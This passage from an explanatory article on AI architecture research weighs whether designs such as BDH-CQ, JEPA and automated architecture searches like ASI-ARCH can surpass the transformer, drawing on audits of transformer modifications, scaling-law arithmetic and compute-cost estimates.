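Here K is the number of examples and F is another trained part. After a set number of rounds, the network turns H into an answer. A reasoning language model writes out its intermediate steps in words, but BDH-CQ keeps them as numbers. Pathway has not published the exact form of U and F.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, or 29.5 per cent, with two attempts at each. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. They compare BDH-CQ with GPT-5.6 Luna in its cheapest setting, which scored 34.2 per cent at about 11 times the cost after OpenAI cut its prices. This comparison is between Pathway's own hardware costs and the price OpenAI charges customers.

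The result is probably sound. Two of the paper's co-authors, from other institutions, did the audit that it calls independent, without access to the weights. But Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, as saying he replicated the score himself. He also took it as a sign that architecture, not only scale, can bring the next advance in reasoning.

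The experiment can't support that conclusion. BDH-CQ needs few examples of each new puzzle, but it had already trained on a large collection of ARC-style puzzles, some written by people and many generated by programs. GPT-5.6 Luna is a general language model that can also translate and write code. A fairer comparison would use a transformer with 150 million weights, trained on the same puzzles and allowed the same number of rounds. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model seemed much less exceptional after a similar test.

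To test how far the network's learning extends, Engdahl and colleagues froze it and gave it new tasks that became harder in one respect at a time. It learned arbitrary colour substitutions perfectly, even with up to eight applied at once. It did less well at sorting bars by length. After examples with two to four bars, it was nearly perfect with five, got 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one example with eight bars raised the eight-bar score from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the network often learned to sort the numbers of bars it had seen without learning to sort in general, which is a familiar complaint about transformers.

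Pathway plans to scale its architecture to 600 billion weights and build a full language model with it. Until then, the result shows that a small specialised network can solve simple puzzles with very little compute, but it doesn't show that this architecture needs less data than a transformer.

### Predicting data or predicting the state of the world

LeCun objects mainly to what networks are trained to predict. A language model learns to predict the next token, and many video generators learn to reproduce pixels. A video of a street contains many unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf, and a network that has to reproduce them wastes capacity on things that don't matter. LeCun would instead train the network to predict a summary of the scene that leaves out those details.

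His proposal is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). During training, a program hides part of a video, and the network reduces the error

error = | P(E(x), z) − Ē(y) |

Here x is the visible part, y is the hidden part and z is the hidden part's position. E is an encoder that turns video into a list of numbers, and P predicts the numbers for the hidden part. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. P only has to match the encoder's summary of y, whereas a pixel predictor would have to match y itself.

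With this setup, if the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the prediction would always be right but the network would have learned nothing. The slow copy is there to prevent this, because training adjusts P and E to match the copy's output but never adjusts the copy directly.

Meta tested the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues described in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could predict the result of a movement. The robot is given a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to compare many sequences of movements. It chooses the sequence that should end closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then plans again. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them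 in the right place in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

That is a good result from so little robot data, but the encoder and predictors in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. JEPA specifies how the encoder and predictor fit together, but its main change is to the training objective. If LeCun is right, laboratories should train transformers to predict something else, but they may not have to replace them.

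The other reply to LeCun is that a network may learn the state of the world because this helps it predict data. *Transformer* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of Othello moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the model's internal signals came to represent the positions of the pieces, and the model used them to choose legal moves. In a later experiment, a transformer learned to predict taxi directions in New York almost perfectly, but the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible routes. Learning to predict data can evidently produce a model of the world, but that model may be wrong even when the predictions are accurate.

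Astra's notes in the ARC-AGI-3 games are further evidence for the first possibility, since they describe objects, rules and the expected effects of actions. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, felt vindicated by them and added that the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC-AGI-3 makes such a model easy to build, because nothing moves until the player does and the same action always has the same effect.

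Language models have had less success with physical tasks. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine could walk the robot through a warehouse without hitting anything, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The usual difficulty was grasping objects.

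LeCun could fairly claim this as support, though it is hard to know what caused the failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. With its network unchanged, Astra stood three bottles upright in all 10 attempts, up from 5, and took 4 minutes instead of almost 17. Better control software might also help with the laundry. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations by training two transformers of the same size on the same video, one to predict pixels and the other to predict summaries, and comparing them on the same robot.

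### Who expects a new architecture

| Weakness | Fault of the architecture | Fault of training, data or software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of long inputs | Almost entirely | Summaries and notes reduce the need for long inputs |
| No learning after release | Perhaps in part, since all the weights share one speed | Laboratories choose to freeze the weights; forgetting affects other designs too |
| Need for large amounts of data | Unproven | Transformers learn grammar from 100 million words with suitable training |
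| Poor grasp of the physical world | Unproven | V-JEPA 2 changes what transformers predict |

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level general intelligence. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. The survey took place before most of the results described here. "Current approaches" also covers training and data as well as the transformer, so someone who wanted a new training method but no new architecture would have given the same answer.

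Researchers who have committed their careers to an alternative also disagree about what is missing. Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and later co-founded Sakana AI, blames the field's attachment to one architecture. At a conference in October 2025, he said he was sick of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He recalled that before 2017, researchers spent years on small improvements to recurrent networks, and that the transformer then made most of that work irrelevant. He suspects that people who now adjust transformers are making the same mistake. This history shows how a field can miss a better design, but it isn't evidence that a better one exists now.

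Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less specific. He regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks that AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in the publication Transformer. He complains that models generalise much worse than people do, which could be because of the architecture, the training or both.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is betting on a training method. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn entirely by trial and error, without human examples. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised a similar sum to build models that predict the consequences of actions. Both companies' systems could contain transformers.

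Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, blames the fixed structure of the network. He thinks a language model can only recombine what it has stored, and that it needs an added system of explicit concepts that can change after training. In an early demonstration, his company asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it produced a layered design modelled on a butterfly's wing. When journalists at the publication Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar. They could not judge the quality of the design, but the example doesn't show that language models lack the ability. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

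On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has held since 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the amount and quality of data, and a training objective that can keep scaling. Hassabis gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Transformer adds a practical argument for scaling, which is that language models may reach general intelligence before any rival is ready, especially if they help to design what comes next.

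OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on training would want a design that did the same work with half the compute, even if it believed that the transformer could learn everything. So the hire doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI thinks the transformer has reached its limits.

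## Why a new architecture takes long to find and confirm

To replace the transformer, researchers must find a better design and then show that it is better. The argument that this will be slow rests on five claims. No theory predicts which designs will work, so people have to try them out. Most reported gains disappear in a fair comparison. Small tests can hide large gains. Large tests are expensive. Finally, chips, software and secrecy favour the design that everyone already uses. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and some of it applies only to small improvements.

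### What theory can predict

Theory can sometimes rule out a design, as the proof about copying with a fixed-size memory did. But engineers had used convolution for decades before Lahoti and colleagues proved its advantage in the moving-cat problem, and engineers can't work out what to build next from either result.

Even successful changes often lack an explanation. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tried several ways of adding a gate to the transformer's feed-forward layer. One of them, SwiGLU, computes

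FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here W₁, V and W₂ are learned weights, ⊗ multiplies matching entries, and Swish is a smooth function that reduces negative numbers to near zero. One half of the layer controls how much of the other half passes through. Shazeer's paper offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now a standard part of many language models.

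Theory is better at predicting good training settings than at predicting how well an untried network will perform. One mathematical analysis implies that the best batch size, the amount of data a network processes between updates, grows as the total amount of data to the power 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured powers of 0.49 and 0.46 for two language-model designs. The best learning rate was harder to predict, and their fitted formulas were off by 35 and 23 per cent on average. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting an untried network's loss from its design.

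### Two audits of proposed improvements

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with an experiment in which the changed version performs better. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) compared more than 40 variants with an ordinary transformer of 223 million weights, using the same code library and, wherever possible, the same training settings. They trained each network on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on understanding language, summarising articles and answering questions from memory. They also trained each design from random weights to translate English into German.

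Most of the variants did no better than the ordinary transformer. Some of the exceptions were small changes, such as SwiGLU, which lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others had more weights or ran more slowly, and several had been developed in the same code library. A good result on one task also didn't guarantee a good result on another. Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers, did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at translation, but scored 54.3 on language understanding, compared with the ordinary transformer's 71.7.

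The team considered whether its own mistakes could explain so many failures. It asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code, and the six who replied all approved it. It also tried to improve one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by testing 25 configurations. The best lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues concluded that changes to the transformer often do not carry over to other code and other tasks. However, failing to fix one design is weak evidence about the others. The success of changes from the same library could also mean that details of the code held back changes from elsewhere.

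Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent ran a similar audit of newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They tested 20 designs with 1.2 billion weights each, including an unmodified baseline that already used SwiGLU. They trained every network on about 23 billion tokens and compared the networks mainly by average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense.

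Two runs of the same design give different scores because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Three runs of the baseline scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53. The team expressed each new design's score, x, as a distance from the baseline:

z = (x − m) / s

The baseline's mean score was 48.29, with a standard deviation of 0.208. A change called Softpick scored 49.22, about 4.5 standard deviations higher. The team counted any difference of more than 2 standard deviations, in either direction, as a possible effect.

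If each of the 19 changes has a 5 per cent chance of passing that threshold by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 per cent. To reduce this risk, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each change has to meet a threshold of about 0.26 per cent.

| Compared with the baseline | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
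| Better | 6 | 2 |
| No clear difference | 7 | 12 |
| Worse | 6 | 5 |

The two survivors were Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal numbers. When the team increased the networks to 3 billion weights, HybridNorm failed to train in three attempts with different random starts. Each time, the calculation broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A likely reason, based on earlier theory, is that rescaling after a layer rather than before it can make the signals less stable as a network gets deeper.

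The type of change did not predict the result. Softpick and sigmoid attention both drop the rule that a token's attention weights add up to 1, yet at 1.2 billion parameters Softpick scored highest and sigmoid attention lowest.

A laboratory that ranks designs by loss alone could accept a bad change to attention. Sigmoid attention, which converts each attention score separately into a number between 0 and 1, had a loss only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline's, but its average on the tests was 32.2, about 16 points lower. SSMax, another change to attention, had a loss 3.0 per cent worse and scored 6 points lower. Loss was a better guide to some other changes, such as AttnRes, which alters how information passes between layers. AttnRes also scored 6 points lower, but its loss was 13 per cent worse. The mismatch between loss and test scores is a problem for scaling laws, since they usually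 predict loss.

The audit's main limitation is that it did not tune the training settings for each change. Zhao and colleagues gave every design the same learning rate and schedule so that extra tuning could not explain a win. This fairly tests whether a change works in an existing training recipe, but some of the changes that failed might have worked in a different one. As a precedent, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recalls that researchers long considered SGD, a simple training algorithm, inherently worse for transformers than Adam, the usual one. A later study found only a very small gap with the right settings. The Tencent networks also read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the audit could not detect benefits for long texts, which are part of the case for sigmoid attention.

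The results at 3 billion weights are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes or combinations that completed training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run might explain part of these gains, but even the smallest was over four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion weights. The ranking also differed greatly from the one at the smaller size. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination that had shown no clear benefit at 1.2 billion weights came first. Many small changes may therefore bring real gains that a single run at 1.2 billion weights is too noisy to detect.

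### Gains that grow with compute

A compute-equivalent gain is the number of times less compute a new method needs to match the old one's performance. If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C and the new one reaches it with C/8, the gain is 8. This number can depend on C. Suppose the old design's loss is L0 + a·C^(−g) and the new one's is L0 + b·C^(−k), with the same floor, L0. Setting the two losses equal gives

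gain(C) = (a/b)^(1/k) · C^(1 − g/k)

If g and k are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If k is larger than g, the gain grows with compute. For example, with g = 0.08 and k = 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so it grows tenfold when compute grows 100,000-fold. A small trial would greatly understate the value of such a design.

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017.

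| Point of comparison | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor, a stricter target | 29 |
| Typical compute of 2017, by extrapolation | about 77 |

Their transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and their LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. The largest of these networks had about a fortieth as many weights as the smaller networks in the Tencent audit, so the figure of 77 depends on extending the fitted curves well beyond the experiments. Other researchers have made similar estimates for the same transition, one of 60 and another of 20 to 50.

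The comparison also used a modern transformer, with improvements made after 2017. To check their effect, the team removed several of them, including changes to the feed-forward layer and the position markers, and the loss still fell with compute at nearly the same rate. The transformer's growing advantage therefore seems to come from the change of architecture rather than the later refinements. However, the LSTM had only one layer, and little research exists on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

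The team also found that gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the improvements it measured individually gives 21.7, but together they gave only 7.9. Researchers who want to combine several promising changes therefore have to test the combination as well as each change.

These results support a weaker claim than the argument for slowness makes. The transformer's advantage was already eightfold in tiny networks, which careful researchers would have noticed, although they could not have seen from small tests how large it would become. A design that does worse at small scale and better at large scale would be much easier to miss. Gundlach and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, but the Vision Transformer showed a similar pattern with data. It overtook the ResNet only on the larger collections of pictures, so a researcher who had only a small collection would have rejected it.

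### What a fair test costs

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues presented ArchSpace, a public platform for testing changes to language models. Their procedure illustrates what a fair test requires. A researcher first publishes the proposed change, the reason for it and a plan for testing it. The new design and an established one then train on the same data at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Fitting a scaling law to each design's results shows whether the new one gives a lower loss, and whether its advantage grows or shrinks with compute.

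The totals below depend mostly on how much tuning the new design gets. They are simple sums for the new design alone, and the last row uses the platform's example of 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Reusing parts of runs would lower the totals somewhat.

| What the researcher adjusts | Training runs | Total compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the established design's best settings are reused | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
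| Network size, with four to six sizes per budget | 20 to 30 | 5.8 × 10²⁰ to 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Network size, learning rate and batch size | 320 to 480 | 9 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²² |

Reusing the old settings is reasonable if the two designs are similar. If they are very different, it has the same weakness as the Tencent audit, and fixing that can take nearly 100 times as much compute.

A design that passes moves on to a longer test. The researcher trains a network of about a billion weights on roughly 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more with longer passages of text, and tests it on mathematics, general knowledge and finding information in long documents. One such run takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Wang and colleagues' entire search for good settings for one of their reference designs took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 11 times as much.

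They also found that shortcuts can be misleading. Their formula, fitted to the shorter runs, predicted a learning rate for the long run, but the rate they finally chose was 3.6 times higher. Stopping runs early to compare them would have been more misleading. Near the end of training, a program lowers the learning rate, which usually reduces the loss sharply. Just before this stage, the run that eventually had the lowest loss ranked eighth of 11, and the run that ranked first ended with the highest loss.

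The predictions of loss were better, falling within 0.5 per cent for runs with up to ten times the largest budget. On these curves, a 0.5 per cent difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 10 per cent difference in compute, so the method is accurate enough to detect a design that needs half as much compute.

The largest models use far more compute than this. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 380,000 times the highest of the five budgets and about 26,000 times the compute of the longer run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released a year later, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

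Over such a distance, a small error in the slope matters. Suppose a new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In tests, this gain seems neither to grow nor to shrink with compute, but the exponent of C that describes its growth could be off by 0.05 in either direction. At the scale of Llama 3.1, the gain could then be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.9. A company that adopted the design might save almost two thirds of its compute or need a quarter more. Intermediate runs would narrow this range but add to the cost.

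A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 1,000 hours for the longer ArchSpace run, 11,000 hours for the full search and 26 million hours for Llama 3.1. At a rent of $3 an hour, these would cost about $3,000, $33,000 and $79 million. A university group can therefore afford a decent test of a new language-model design, but not to show that it works at the size where companies would use it.

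ArchSpace tests only language models. To show that an architecture is general, researchers would need to run similar experiments on images, sound, robot movements and scientific data, and compare it with an established specialist architecture in each. In 2021, Narang and colleagues recommended more modest tests, asking inventors to try their changes in several code libraries and, if possible, outside language. Few fields have reference results like ArchSpace's, so researchers would have to produce many of those first.

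### How chips, software and secrecy favour the transformer

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that some ideas win because they suit the available chips and software rather than because they are better. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant only after they began to be trained on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in video frames. A year later, a Stanford team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

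The transformer suits these chips well because, in training, it processes all the tokens of a text at once, mostly through large matrix multiplications, whereas an LSTM processes them one after another. A rival built on other operations starts with slower software. One example from the Google audit is product key memory, which looks up a few entries in a large learned table for each token. It lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798 but trained at only a fourteenth of the ordinary transformer's speed, so a team with a deadline would probably have dropped it. Narang and colleagues attributed its enormous number of operations to an inefficient implementation in their code library.

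This disadvantage can delay a good design, but it doesn't have to be permanent. Graphics chips run the simplest form of recurrence poorly, but Gated DeltaNet, the memory layer in Alibaba's hybrids, uses a form that can process many tokens in parallel. New software can take months, while a new chip takes years, so the designs most at risk are those that no software can make efficient on current chips.

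Researchers also pay much more attention to designs from companies. Wang and colleagues surveyed 2,919 papers on language-model architecture from the three years to October 2026. About a third came from universities and independent researchers working without other partners, but these papers received less than 10 per cent of the citations. However, Wang and colleagues counted a paper as industry work if even one author belonged to a company, a government body or a non-profit institute outside a university. Citations also don't measure quality, and company papers may attract more of them because they report larger experiments and come with models that people can use. The survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers are overlooking good designs.

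Because companies keep their failures private, one team may spend months on an idea that another has already rejected. Secrecy probably delays public confirmation more than discovery, since a large laboratory could already be using a better architecture in its products.

### The case for a quick step

The transformer is the best evidence that a new architecture can arrive quickly. Its paper had eight authors, who trained their largest network for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. This took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the highest ArchSpace budget. Translation systems had used attention alongside recurrence since 2014. The team's central step was to remove the recurrence, which required neither a new theory nor an enormous amount of compute.

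Large improvements also avoid many of the problems in the two audits, where noise was such an obstacle because most of the changes improved performance so little. A design with an eightfold compute-equivalent gain would stand out even in the ArchSpace test that uses the least compute, since its run at 10¹⁹ FLOP would nearly match the established design's run at 10²⁰. Past progress seems to have depended heavily on such jumps. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023 to the change from LSTM to transformer.

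Compute for experiments also keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The compute that trained Llama 3.1 would be enough for about 2,700 of the most thorough five-budget tests on ArchSpace. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models. For a laboratory of that size, compute is no longer much of a barrier to small tests, and there is enough to repeat the best ones at a larger scale.

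But the transformer is a single example, chosen because it succeeded. It also looks simple partly because of hindsight. "Attention Is All You Need" credits one author with testing "countless model variants", and three years passed between the first use of attention in translation and the decision to drop recurrence, even though many capable groups were working on translation.

The years since 2017 suggest that a better architecture is hard to find. Researchers now have far more compute, and the ArchSpace survey alone found nearly 3,000 papers on language-model architecture. Yet no published design has shown an advantage over the transformer comparable to the transformer's own advantage over the LSTM. Hybrids mainly make long inputs more efficient to process. A new design must also beat a stronger baseline than the transformer did. Few people had studied how to scale LSTMs, whereas engineers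 have spent nine years refining the transformer's training settings and software, so a new design could have a real advantage and still perform worse in its first comparisons.

The argument for slow progress is therefore most convincing for small gains and for confirming any design at full scale. It gives much less reason to think a large gain would go unnoticed once someone had built and tested the right design. More compute lets laboratories test more ideas, but people still have to come up with them, unless programs can do that too.

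## Whether the search can be automated

In neural architecture search, a program proposes network designs, trains them and uses their scores to decide what to try next. Such programs have produced useful improvements, but none as large as the step from recurrent networks to the transformer. Researchers have recently started using language models to propose the designs, and some expect these models to find the next major architecture themselves.

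### A space, a method and a cheap test

Anyone who sets up a search must decide which designs the program can consider. A simple search might fix the number of layers at 12 and allow five kinds of layer at each position, which gives 5¹², or about 244 million, designs. Even if each test took only an hour, testing them all on a single chip would take about 28,000 years. The program therefore needs a method for choosing which designs to try, such as random choice or evolution, which makes small changes to the best designs so far. It also needs a test that can stand in for full training and needs less computation.

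A cheap test is useful if it ranks designs in roughly the order that full training would. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of designs and d is the difference between a design's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Suppose the cheap test ranks five designs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and full training ranks them 2, 3, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 0.6, and the design that was best after full training came third in the cheap test. Real tests can be about this unreliable. Wijaya (2026) trained 20 small networks for five minutes and again for two hours, and found a ρ of 0.54 between the two rankings (*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*).

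In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) asked a language model to write code for small convolutional networks that sort tiny photographs into ten classes. A program ran the code and discarded anything that crashed. It trained each remaining network for one pass through the pictures, recorded the accuracy, and rejected near-copies of earlier designs. The remaining designs that scored at least 40 per cent joined the language model's training data, and after further training the model wrote the next batch.

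Over 22 rounds, the average accuracy rose from 28 to 49 per cent, and the share of working designs that reached 40 per cent accuracy rose from 2 to 93 per cent. Ordinary hand-made networks scored 35 to 45 per cent in the same test. Khalid and colleagues do not claim that their networks would beat hand-made ones after full training, and such a short test favours designs that learn quickly over designs that end up best. The prompt allowed only standard parts, so the loop could only have produced convolutional networks.

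### Google's searches and the random baseline

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, made the field famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A recurrent network, the controller, described an image network one choice at a time, such as the size of each window and which layers to connect. A program trained the result and measured its accuracy, R, on held-back pictures. It then changed the controller's weights, θ, by

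Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log P

where P is the probability that the controller gave to this design, ∇ log P is the change in weights that would raise P fastest, η is the step size and b is an average of earlier accuracies. A design that beat the average became more likely, and one that fell short became less likely. The search used 800 graphics chips and trained 12,800 networks. The best was about level with the leading hand-made designs on small photographs.

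A year later, the Google team searched only for a small block of layers and stacked copies of it to make a large network. The search took 500 chips four days, or 48,000 chip-hours, and the resulting network beat the best hand-made one on ImageNet by 1.2 percentage points. In 2018, a group that included Zoph and Le cut the search to less than a day on one chip by having candidates share the weights of a single large network.

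To test how much the clever search methods contributed, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same spaces, keeping the borrowed weights (*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, 2019). Random choice gave the best result of any automated method on a text benchmark and came close to the best on small photographs. People had already filled the spaces with good designs, so a clever method could improve little on random choice. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers on search methods included enough information for others to reproduce its results exactly.

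Google also tried to improve the transformer this way. For the Evolved Transformer (2019), a program started with the ordinary transformer and made random changes to it, keeping those that improved English-to-German translation. The search ran on 200 of Google's AI chips for about a week. The winning design combined attention with convolution and gates. It had a clear advantage over the ordinary transformer in very small networks, but a much smaller one in large networks. In the later audit by Narang and colleagues, it ended with a slightly higher loss than the ordinary transformer.

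Primer (2021) began from more basic operations, such as adding and multiplying. Its two main changes were to square the output of the function in the feed-forward layer and to add a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. Primer reported that a network with 1.9 billion weights needed a third of the usual compute. Squaring that output has since become common, and the network Wijaya started from used it.

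### Why searches return familiar designs

A search program can only combine the parts it is given. If those parts are attention, convolution and gates, the best design it finds will be some arrangement of them. In 2016, such a search could have found the architecture in *Attention Is All You Need*, since attention was already a known part, but only if somebody had allowed designs without recurrence.

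A wider space, however, is harder to search. In 2020, a Google team gave an evolutionary program called AutoML-Zero only basic mathematical operations, and it rediscovered small neural networks and gradient descent. This was impressive, but almost all the programs in such a space are useless, so AutoML-Zero used an enormous amount of computation to reach ideas that people had known for decades.

The same limit appears in a recent search for networks that solve physics equations. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026) compares agents based on language models with agents that follow fixed rules. Both kinds of agent stack ready-made blocks, such as Fourier layers, attention and convolution. On one of the five problems, fitting a curve made of separate pieces, the language-model agents' three winners had an average error of 0.0417, compared with 0.0405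 for the rule-based agents' winners. The language-model agents chose more varied combinations of blocks, but this didn't reduce the error on that problem.

### Language models that write the code

A language model can change any line of a network's code, so nobody has to list in advance the parts a search may use. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 per cent. This improved the software that runs the architecture but did not change the architecture itself.

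*ArchAgent* (2026) describes a search of this kind for chip design, in which agents devised rules for what a processor should keep in its fast memory. Within two days, the agents found rules that beat the best earlier ones by 5.3 per cent on one set of workloads. Such rules can be scored in a simulator, without building a chip, but the only reliable way to score a network design is to train it.

The best-known attempt to apply the method to network design is ASI-ARCH, which a group in Shanghai announced in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. A revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drops the comparison with AlphaGo. The system tried to improve DeltaNet, the fixed-memory layer that preceded Gated DeltaNet. One language model proposed a change and wrote the code, another corrected errors,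 and a third analysed the results. The system could also consult about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers by human researchers.

It gave each design a score:

fitness = ⅓ [ σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + J ]

σ is a function that limits how much an extreme result can count. J is a language model's opinion of the design, from 0 to 1, including how elegant and original it is. A third of the score therefore didn't depend on how well the network performed.

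| Stage | Weights | Designs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| Verification | 340 million | about 150 | 105 counted as better than earlier designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average |

The project took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Xu and colleagues point out that Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by only 0.34 points in the same test. They also found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably brings more discoveries.

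Those claims are too strong. The number of designs that pass a fixed threshold grows in a straight line whenever a steady share of candidates passes it, even if the best design never improves. The final differences are also small. Gated DeltaNet, which people developed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in this comparison, so a gap of that size may mean little. On the six tests not used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of only 0.29 points.

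The new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. All five trained on 15 billion tokens, as DeltaNet did, so a comparison at equal computing time would have been less favourable to them.

Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. In the 105 successful designs, it traced 48.6 per cent of ideas to the human papers and 44.8 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed the remaining 6.6 per cent as original. In the other designs, it classed 10.4 per cent as original. The best designs mostly added gates and short convolutions, as the Evolved Transformer had.

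When the group applied the lessons to three other fixed-memory designs, the scores rose by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. These gains are encouraging, but all three designs process text. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), a Russian press report, also says the advantage holds only for one type of design on selected tests. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it probably describes the same search and shouldn't count as a second success.

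ASI-ARCH did better than OpenEvolve, an open-source version of the general-purpose AlphaEvolve approach, when both used the same language model and had 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a usable network in 37 per cent of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8 per cent. ASI-ARCH's lowest loss was 6.4 per cent below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9 per cent below. OpenEvolve can change any line of code, but that freedom helps less if most of the changes break the network.

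### Searches in 2026

Wijaya ran the most careful comparison, though with tiny networks of about 8.6 million weights. An agent based on GPT-5.4 edited a transformer's code and kept each change that lowered the loss after five minutes of training. In one control, the agent could change only the training settings. In another, a program picked the architecture at random. Wijaya repeated this for English text, proteins and SMILES, a notation for molecules as strings of characters.

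On English, the loss fell from 1.153 to 1.147 bits per byte when the agent changed only the settings, and to 1.123 when it could also change the architecture. On SMILES, the agent did better when it left the architecture alone. The results for proteins did not clearly favor either approach. On English, the agent's search was not significantly more efficient than random choice, much as Li and Talwalkar had found seven years earlier. However, a real difference could easily go undetected with three to five runs of each kind.

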